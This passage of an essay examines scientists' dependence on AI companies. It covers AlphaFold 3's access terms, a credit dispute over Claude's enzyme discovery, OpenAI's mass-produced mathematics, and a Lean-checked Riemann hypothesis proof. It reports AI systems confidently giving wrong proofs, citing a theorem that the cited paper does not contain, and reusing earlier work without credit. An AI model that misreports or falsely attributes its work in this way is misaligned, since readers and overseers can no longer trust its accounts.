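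In all this work, people choose the problem and can reject a prediction that an experiment contradicts. If AlphaFold disappeared, laboratories could still determine structures, though more slowly. The skill most at risk is probably obtaining a first map without starting from a predicted shape, since few students now need to learn it.

### AlphaFold 3 and the terms of access

AlphaFold2 is very unlikely to become unavailable, because Google DeepMind published its code in 2021 and laboratories around the world have copies. When its successor, AlphaFold 3, appeared in *Nature* in May 2024, the company gave scientists access through a website instead of publishing the code. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. This makes it much more valuable commercially, and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, was using it to develop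 medicines. The website allowed ten predictions a day at first, for non-commercial purposes only, and offered a short list of small molecules, so chemists could not test their own drug candidates.

Academics objected partly because they could not fully check AlphaFold 3. Hundreds signed an open letter to *Nature*, whose own policy normally requires authors to share code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's organisers, had reviewed the article for the journal and said he had asked for the code and not received it. Reviewers and readers could see what AlphaFold 3 predicted for the cases the website allowed, but they could not run it on hard cases of their own choosing, as scientists had been able to do with AlphaFold2 through CASP.

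When the code came out that November, anyone could download it for non-commercial use. But the code can't make predictions without the trained network, which the company gave, at its discretion, only to academics who applied. The terms forbade them to train a competing system on the network's output.

Open alternatives came quickly. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and MIT researchers released Boltz-1 two months later. The Chinese technology company ByteDance released Protenix, and an academic and industrial consortium followed with a preview of OpenFold3 in 2025. Both companies and universities are allowed to use these systems. Boltz-2, also released in 2025, estimates both where a drug will bind and how tightly.

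Open models thus matched AlphaFold 3, or came close, within about a year and a half. But in February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a new proprietary drug-design system and said that it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a test with unfamiliar drug–protein pairs. The company did not release the system or explain how it works, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

The substitutes were possible because *Nature* had published a detailed description of the method and the Protein Data Bank is open to everyone. As Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out, AlphaFold's strength comes from specialised data that took decades to collect. Experimenters chose to make that data public, for rivals as well as Google DeepMind to use. By contrast, a scientist who shares an unfinished manuscript with a general AI assistant does not mean to make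 it public.

### The dispute over a new enzyme system

In September 2026 a public quarrel broke out over that difference. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had set up its own biology laboratory in the spring. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the laboratory's first result, which the company said Claude had reached "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

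The scientists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 copies of Claude, acting as agents that plan and carry out their own tasks, examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each. One agent, reading raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, noticed a pattern that repeated at regular intervals beside the gene for an enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

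Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It consists of the enzyme, a partner protein and the row of repeats, which resembles the one in CRISPR. The enzyme was already known, and the company claims only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system, according to the Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*. Nobody yet knows what ART does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding preliminary but said it might be a new mechanism for editing genes.

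Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times) that Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022. A company he advised filed a patent in 2023 that covered them and named him as a co-inventor. He and his colleagues nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages, the large viruses that carry them, but had not yet published their results.

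However, they had shared them with Claude. Mestre had used it for code, drafting and administration over three years, and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of the jumbotron manuscript. He was also struck that, in Anthropic's account, Claude had shown that the viruses really use the repeats by retrieving data from a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA produced during an infection. Mestre's group had analysed the same data for the same purpose a year earlier, and had told Claude about it. The newspaper reviewed his messages and files, which seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research.

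Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biologists had no access to those transcripts. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He offered two possible explanations. One was that Claude had been trained on his material. The other, which he found more likely, was that Anthropic's scientists had known more and steered the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

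### What outsiders can and cannot check

Anyone with the training can look up the viral DNA and see whether the repeats are there, and other laboratories can test what the repeats do. It is much harder to establish where the idea came from.

Some of the evidence favours Anthropic. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that transcripts of the search show Claude spotting the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Scientists also often reach the same result independently. Amodei said that a Stanford team had separately described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Even the shared use of the 2022 experiment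 may mean little, since a group that wants to know which RNA these viruses produce will look for that kind of data.

However, jumbotrons are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence, so Mestre doubted that the agents could have found them so quickly. The preprint's evidence does not fully resolve this doubt, because a model that reacts to repeats would do so whether or not it had learned from somewhere that repeats beside this kind of enzyme were worth reporting.

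Anthropic's denial also does not rule out his preferred explanation. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told Zimmer that he had discussed these systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew of them. Anthropic's biologists could have learned of them through ordinary conversation, without anyone opening a chat log. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist in Texas, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists and that its lead author came from Doudna's laboratory. They chose the family of enzymes and supplied five examples to start from. They did not publish their exact instructions, so outsiders cannot judge how much the wording revealed.

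On this evidence, the claim that Claude made the discovery with little human direction is unproven, and so is the suspicion that it drew on Mestre's work. Mestre can prove what he typed into Claude, but only Anthropic can establish what the company did with that text, because it holds the training data, the access records and the full transcripts of the search. An independent examiner with access to all three could settle most of the matter. Until then, a scientist has to take the word of a company that sells her the tool, competes with her for discoveries and profits if the public believes that its model makes them alone. Hardwig's physicists were in a stronger position because their notebooks were not stored by their rivals.

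A second overlap followed in November. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped show that bacteria and their viruses can make vaults, hollow protein shells of unknown purpose already known from animal and plant cells. The company's scientists chose 44 candidate genes with Claude's help and put them into bacteria, where seven of the genes produced vault-like particles. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), a Russian news report, Mestre said he had been using Claude to write a program that models how similar proteins assemble into bacterial and viral vaults, and he found the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic again denied that his work had played any part.

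Two coincidences are more troubling than one, but perhaps only slightly, because a company that searches billions of proteins for oddities in bacteria and viruses will keep running into the projects of people who specialise in them. Outside biologists were more interested in how much Claude had contributed to the vault result. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, said it was hard to separate Claude's contribution from that of the company's enormous resources. Yuzhen Ye, a bioinformatician at Indiana University, thought the work owed at least as much to conventional experiments as to AI.

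Whatever the truth about either case, scientists have begun to change their behaviour. Shipman said that colleagues were asking whether AI companies train on their prompts, and mathematicians raised the same worry about OpenAI that month. Mestre had "completely switched" his way of doing science to work with Claude, but he stopped using it and moved to other companies' models. He will have to rely on similar assurances from those companies.

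Better terms of service would help. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an option for business customers that keeps their data in storage they control, which the company says gives them complete privacy. Mestre, however, had used a private account. A laboratory can also run an open model on its own computers, as many already do with Boltz, or might one day use a publicly governed one. Otherwise a scientist can keep her best unpublished ideas to herself, but then the AI cannot help with the work for which she most needs a capable partner.

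## The mathematics that OpenAI released in autumn 2026

Mestre chose to work with Claude, but most mathematicians could not choose to work with the unreleased model that upset their field in autumn 2026, because only OpenAI could run it. The company picked the problems, and mathematicians learned of the results when OpenAI published them.

### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The first of these results concerned the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, on which both aircraft designers and weather forecasters rely. For a fluid of constant density, the equations express Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration:

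∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid moving with velocity *u*. The right side adds up what pushes on it: differences in the pressure *p*, friction within the fluid (its viscosity, *ν*), and any outside force *f*, such as gravity or a propeller.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time. A real fluid cannot, so such a "blow-up" would mean that the equations had stopped describing it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them would qualify. Statements A and B hold that without an outside force, motion that starts smoothly stays smooth forever. C and D hold that under some smooth outside force, it can break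 down. (A and C concern a fluid filling endless space, B and D one whose motion repeats periodically in space.)

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. This leaves A and B open, because a fluid that blows up under the right external force might never do so without one. Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?* reports that some mathematicians therefore think the proof sidesteps the question most of them had in mind, although the prize rules allow such a proof.

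The difficulty was to find a flow *u* that blows up while the force *f* stays smooth, as the prize requires. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and then solve the equation for the force that would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too, and the result proves nothing of interest.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his former doctoral adviser Diego Córdoba. They built flows out of an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer is well behaved and needs only a smooth force. Together the layers blow up, but the combined force was rough. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

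OpenAI reports that it started the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones, with separate groups trying to prove and to disprove the Navier–Stokes conjecture. About 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The company's researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison calculated that the output for all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model.

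The agents found the argument, but people chose which problem to use the computers on and when to change approach. They could do so partly because they had heard a rumour that a solution was within reach, and because earlier work by two human mathematicians had shown a way to approach the problem.

### The paper and the Lean version

The written proof is 166 pages long. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into the proof assistant Lean, whose kernel accepted it. Mathematicians could therefore have some confidence in the result within hours of seeing it, whereas refereeing a paper of that length normally takes months or years.

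They still had to make sure that the formal statement was the right one. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a theoretical computer scientist's post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that nobody needs to write Lean by hand any more because AI can produce it. One reader replied that unless you know Lean, you do not know what you have formalised.

In October, according to Hindustan Times, researchers found places where the paper and the Lean version do not fully match, though they did not show that the result is wrong. If the formal theorem differs from Clay's statement C, the kernel has certified something other than what OpenAI announced. If only the arguments differ, the theorem is still verified, but anyone reading the paper to learn why it is true may be studying steps that no program has checked.

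In late October the Clay Institute had not ruled, and OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. The result is probably verified, subject to that question about the statement, but it is much less well understood. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, told NPR that it had been hard to extract any human understanding from it. The proof builds on Martínez-Zoroa's own method, so he should be among the readers best placed to understand it, yet he described the paper to Mint as "a bit of a Frankenstein of different parts of research".

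Some of this may only be bad writing, which people can fix. But a little evidence suggests that AI proofs also differ from human ones in structure. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with those in Thomas Heath's English edition, looking at which earlier results each proof uses. The two were more likely to differ when the proofs were more complex. Euclid's propositions are very different from fluid dynamics, but if the same pattern holds there, the complex AI proofs that people most need help with will also be the least familiar to them.

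### Who deserved the credit?

The rumour that prompted OpenAI concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who later worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. They had spent about a year extending the Madrid programme using models from several companies, including OpenAI. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They had planned to make the proof readable before publishing it, but they hurried after word reached OpenAI and published about 12 hours before the company did. Buckmaster called one of their papers "AI slop" and apologised for it.

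OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on that result and claimed Navier–Stokes for itself. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also said it was unlikely, but could not be ruled out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Buckmaster said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was accusing no one.

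Anthropic denied outright that it had trained Claude on user transcripts when Mestre raised a similar suspicion two weeks later. OpenAI's answer was more candid, but more worrying for scientists deciding what to share with a chatbot. A company that has mixed many users' data into a model's training may be unable to establish afterwards what a particular user contributed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of whether researchers can trust the laboratories' tools with unpublished work.

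Almost everyone agrees that the solution owes a debt to the Madrid pair, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, was "thrilled" by the solution and called the two the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to solve the problem themselves.

The race also changed how researchers use Lean. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* points out that they now use it as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they can explain it. A mathematician who waits until she understands her proof may lose the credit to someone who claims the theorem first.

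### Seven hundred papers in one day

On 6 October OpenAI published far more results, apparently from the same model. It grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, roughly one for each open problem. Nearly every manuscript came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

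Some sources give a total of 719 manuscripts because OpenAI soon withdrew three. None of the three had a Lean proof, as thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. By mid-October the company had also revised 14 others.

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims full solutions for about 234 (63%) of the 372 problems that news reports often said the model had solved. It claims solutions of special cases for another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims full solutions for roughly 6% of them. The company has not said which problems the model failed to solve, and it published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results.

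Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the problems came with formal proofs. Two days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that 42%, or about 156, had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal versions, which probably explains the difference. By either count, more than half of the results had no formal proof, and Leech and colleagues warned that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

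Two of the most important results differ greatly in how easy they are to check. The first concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but within that strip they could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge, which narrows higher up the strip. The model's 199-page proof shows that none of these zeros has real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The Lean statement of the theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function already in Lean's main library, so there is little room for a mistake in the statement. Outsiders have rerun the Lean check of the proof.

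The second result is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed those results when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a reader who checked all 62 pages would still not know whether the theorem is true.

### How often are such proofs right?

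The low number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the papers without formal proofs are correct, since few people can have read many of them in ten days. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, offers better evidence about AI proofs in general. It tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have recently solved in their own research but not published, so no system can have seen the answers.

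*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the June test. Contributors could discuss their problems with an AI system only if the provider kept no data, and they could not work for AI companies while they took part. The organisers discarded candidate problems whose answers followed quickly from published work. They ran each AI system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help, and gave the solutions animal names so that referees would not know which system had written them. At least two experts in the field graded each solution. The first round, in February, was much looser, and participants ran their own systems.

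| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Formal grading | no | yes, blind | yes, blind |
| Public models without added software | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Best system built on such models | not tested | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The February figure comes from the organisers' trial of two public models. The models confidently produced proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct, as The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports. OpenAI tried the same problems with an unreleased model and some help from human experts. It first thought six of its proofs were probably right, then revised that to at least five. OpenAI admits in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the process was not as clean as it would have liked.

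ProofCouncil was the best system in both June and October. An academic team built the software, which calls several companies' models many times and has them check one another's work. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got two more answers right in October than in June, and that OpenAI's model, used on its own, improved by the same amount. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's June score only as six or seven. Each round used new problems, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but each round also allowed longer human proofs than the last, so the improvement is hard to explain by easier problems.

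The referees' comments may be more useful than the scores. In June they found that AI proofs often covered the routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. On a problem set by the geometer Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to one of his earlier papers. The theorem was practically the one it had to prove, and the paper does not contain it. On a problem about random processes, the same model misquoted a published result at the decisive point. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. ProofCouncil solved that problem correctly by a new route and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had.

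Here too, some solutions did not properly credit earlier work. Two systems answering a question by Richard Schwartz followed his earlier paper closely enough to reuse its labels but left it out of their references. The referees called the mathematics correct but said a journal would probably have rejected one of these solutions at once if a person had submitted it. Citations had improved by October, but the referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

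OpenAI's internal model is much stronger than any of the systems that First Proof tested, and these error rates do not affect a proof with a sound Lean version. But in the papers without one, a careful reader would expect the same kinds of errors, with the worst at the hardest steps.

Finding them takes a lot of work. In June, First Proof needed 30 experts to grade 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. Many of OpenAI's papers are over 100 pages long, and even if they were all as short as those solutions, grading them would take more than 18 panels of that size.

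### The Fields medallists' objection

In June, mathematicians had agreed on shared principles for AI, the Leiden Declaration (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). Soon after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a group of Fields medallists went further and issued a public statement on what they called the "severe misalignment of AI in mathematics". In their coverage of the October release, Hindustan Times and Mint both reported 28 signatories and more than 8,000 endorsements from other researchers, though Hindustan Times at one point gave the number of signatories as 25.

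The medallists argue that mathematicians value open problems mainly for what people invent while trying to solve them. AI companies use the same problems to test their models. When a model settles one with a proof that nobody can learn from, mathematicians lose the reason to look for the techniques and questions that the problem might have inspired. Martin Hairer, one of the signatories, told Mint that AI left unchecked would "sterilise the field". Terence Tao has written in *Nature* of "proof indigestion", and a Bloomberg column in Mint reports his view that mathematics may be moving from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". When proofs are abundant, a correct proof is less useful to other researchers unless they can work out why the result is true.

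The argument applies well to Navier–Stokes, because people were already making progress on it and might have learned more by finishing it themselves. It applies less well to some of the October results. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming that the zeta function has no zeros near the edge of the critical strip, and these theorems now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands the 199-page proof. Research can also continue after a problem is solved. In one or two cases researchers have already built on OpenAI's results, and mathematicians who know a statement is true can look for a better proof without worrying that no proof exists.

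Many mathematicians were delighted. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist, wrote that a person who had proved the zeta result would have won a Fields Medal immediately. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called 6 October possibly the most important day in the history of mathematics. Kaneenika Sinha, a mathematician in Pune, told The Indian Express that colleagues in her circle were "embracing the new shift with enthusiasm", and that some students had used the release to learn what the open problems in their areas were.

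Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who chairs the editorial advisory board of a large preprint archive, suggested treating the papers as "a notebook full of results from a deceased mathematician" that everyone now has to make sense of. The notebooks of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920 and left thousands of formulas, mostly without proofs, are an encouraging precedent. Mathematicians spent decades proving the formulas and found a good deal of new mathematics in the process. But Ramanujan's readers had a fixed set of notebooks to work through, whereas OpenAI's model can produce another 700 papers before anyone has absorbed the first 700. Someone who spends three years explaining one result may find that the company has published a stronger one in the meantime. The comparison is also too kind to OpenAI, because nobody could question Ramanujan after his death, while OpenAI could let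 mathematicians question its model and had not done so when it published the papers.

### What OpenAI has promised

In its summer announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said it wanted to empower mathematicians with new tools and mentioned free access to its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 researchers. In September it said it had published the Navier–Stokes proof to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and that building accountable systems "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress".

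After the criticism, OpenAI set up an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group asked AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI has since set rules for correcting and citing the papers, promised clearer writing and better references, and said it is looking into letting the mathematical community host future results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) adds that OpenAI will pay for workshops and conferences on the results, and that the advisory group called the release the start of a process.

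These are real concessions, but OpenAI followed the advice only in part. It published promptly and estimated the computing used, but it has not publicly named the model or released most of the prompts. The request for prompt publication is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that results are arriving too fast. If a company holds back a proof, people keep working on a problem it has already solved, but if it publishes everything at once, they have more than they can absorb. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of more than 700 files in one day a show of power and urged researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI. Tao shared the association's statement.

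### An unusual kind of dependence

In one sense, mathematicians hardly depend on this model, because they have never had access to it. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, they could still prove theorems as they did in August, and anyone with a copy of the Lean files could rerun the checks.

A mathematician choosing a problem for the next five years would like to know whether OpenAI's model has already solved it, or has tried and failed, and only the company can tell her. OpenAI also decides which problems the model attempts and when the answers appear. Mathematicians then do most of the slow work of checking, explaining and connecting the results, and OpenAI has offered to pay for some of this work. The company relies on the literature that mathematicians have written and on their recognition of its results, but it does not need any particular mathematician, so they fairly clearly depend on OpenAI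 more than it depends on them.

Biologists who disliked the terms of AlphaFold 3 had open substitutes within about a year and a half. Mathematicians have no comparable substitute yet. The October First Proof test included a system built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that this system scored 0, while the other four scored 9, 7, 4 and 3. First Proof also raises the concern that the cost of computing could become a barrier to basic research. For most of the October results, access to the model looks like the greater obstacle. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000, which many university departments could afford if OpenAI sold them the model.

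The companies also compete for the experts who could check their work. According to Coda Story, Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in July and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI. A mathematician who joins a company may gain access to the best system in the world, but outsiders can no longer count him as an independent judge of its output.

Students have the most to lose, because they do not yet have the expertise that established mathematicians use to judge an AI's proof. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono told an audience of about 150 students, junior researchers and faculty at Berkeley that students might graduate into a profession that no longer existed in the form they expected. He had planned to speak for 50 minutes, but frustrated and sometimes angry questions kept him there for more than two hours. Sinha said that doctoral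 students are now nervous about discussing unfinished work, in case an AI system gets to the result first. If they stop talking to one another, they will lose part of their training.

Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, asked what students should do if they can get a publishable result from an AI system but would miss the training that comes from struggling for it. He also wondered how a department can choose among candidates whose only work has been to understand AI-written proofs, however deeply. A group of 24 mathematicians who met in September to discuss doctoral education gave a partial answer, which was to judge students less by what they write and more by how well they can explain and defend it in person. An examiner can do this no matter who or what wrote the proof, as long as the examiner also understands it.

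## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Buckmaster on the Euler equations, posted a four-page note on his personal website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code with the note, but no paper. He had chosen the problem and guided the search, but he wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and he could not yet have defended the proof in an examination of the kind described above. He is closer than any Go player or biologist to the position of the chemist who can follow her AI partner's explanation for about a page.

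### What the hypothesis says about prime numbers

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8% of those up to a million. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number. For one million, it gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), while the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis limits how far this estimate can be from the true count.

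Bernhard Riemann arrived at it in 1859 by studying the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here *s* is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a finite value only when the real part is above 1, but the function can be extended smoothly to every other *s* except 1 in exactly one way. Leonhard Euler linked the function to primes by showing that the sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/p^s), for each prime *p*.

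Riemann found that each nontrivial zero of this function adds a wave to the estimated number of primes up to *x*. If the zero has real part β, its wave grows roughly like x^β. If β is always 1/2, as the hypothesis states, the errors grow only about as fast as √x, the slowest rate possible. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, Gauss's formula is off by less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. For one million, the limit is about 550 and the actual error is 129.

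Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, all with real part 1/2, but no number of examples could rule out an exception further on. OpenAI's October result was far weaker than the full hypothesis, excluding only zeros with real part above 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The October result allows an error on the order of 10²¹ in estimating that number, while the full hypothesis allows about 2 × 10¹². Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had not expected to see even the October result in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, he called the new result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

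### Six weeks with Claude

Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude existed. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that when he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish broadcaster that his dream was to solve it. In August 2026 Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it produced a new result about the zeta function, which Anthropic published. Alpöge was one of two Anthropic mathematicians who examined that result, so by the autumn he had recent practice in judging Claude's work on the zeta function.

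His note lists 20 dated steps between 6 October and 16 November. OpenAI's release helped to start the work that overtook it, because the first step was a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI had announced that day, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The task there is to limit how many solutions an equation has. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is not zero everywhere but has a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. The difficulty is keeping the degree low while making each zero repeat many times.

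Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so the method does not carry over to the original problem. Alpöge had seen two different ideas work together in what he called a toy setting, and he steered the search towards the analogue for whole numbers. This led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift in the chain was meant to imitate one repeat of a zero.

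Claude suggested that the chain should have √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*. Alpöge singled this out from "tens" of contributions that had left him in awe. The decisive combination came together on 15 November, and the generalized version of the hypothesis followed a day later.

By then Alpöge could no longer follow everything. He admitted he had not mastered some of the mathematics, particularly the theory of higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). HeSimilarly warned in a footnote that his account of the parts Claude had worked out relied on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He told doubters to consult the Lean code, and he had no better evidence for those parts himself than anyone who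 downloaded the files.

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" (newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff, *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). Alpöge seems to deserve the credit this gives him for directing the work. However, his note is the main evidence of who did what, and Anthropic declined to comment on it. He had little personal reason to play down his own part, though his employer gains from a generous account of Claude's. Outsiders also could not try the same collaboration. Alpöge's announcement did not identify the version of Claude, and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes it as an internal one.

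Good advice would probably have steered Alpöge away from the problem. Forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, and in October Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might manage it by 2050. In an exchange that Peter Wildeford posted, Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. This is only one answer, but a scientist who had let Claude decide which problems to work on would have dropped this one, even though Claude was capable of solving it.

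Alpöge did not decide alone when to announce the proof. Late on 15 November he messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask whether he could announce it. Anthropic was about to go public, and he published the day after it did. He wrote that "there was a constraint to respect", called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it. A delay of a few days matters little for a problem that had been open for 167 years, but an academic would not have needed a chief executive's permission.

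### Checking 17 million lines

Nobody has read all the code, which would take a person about 20 months at a line a second for eight hours a day. Instead, people in the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical library) spent a day running programs on it. On 21 November they published a joint statement, endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct".

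To build the library first, dozens of people downloaded Alpöge's 14 archives and compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* reports that they all obtained the same export file, 61,570,595,788 bytes long. This file contains the definitions, statements and logical steps in a form that cannot run. The separate checkers worked from the export because Lean source files can run programs while they compile, and a malicious file might use this to interfere with the check.

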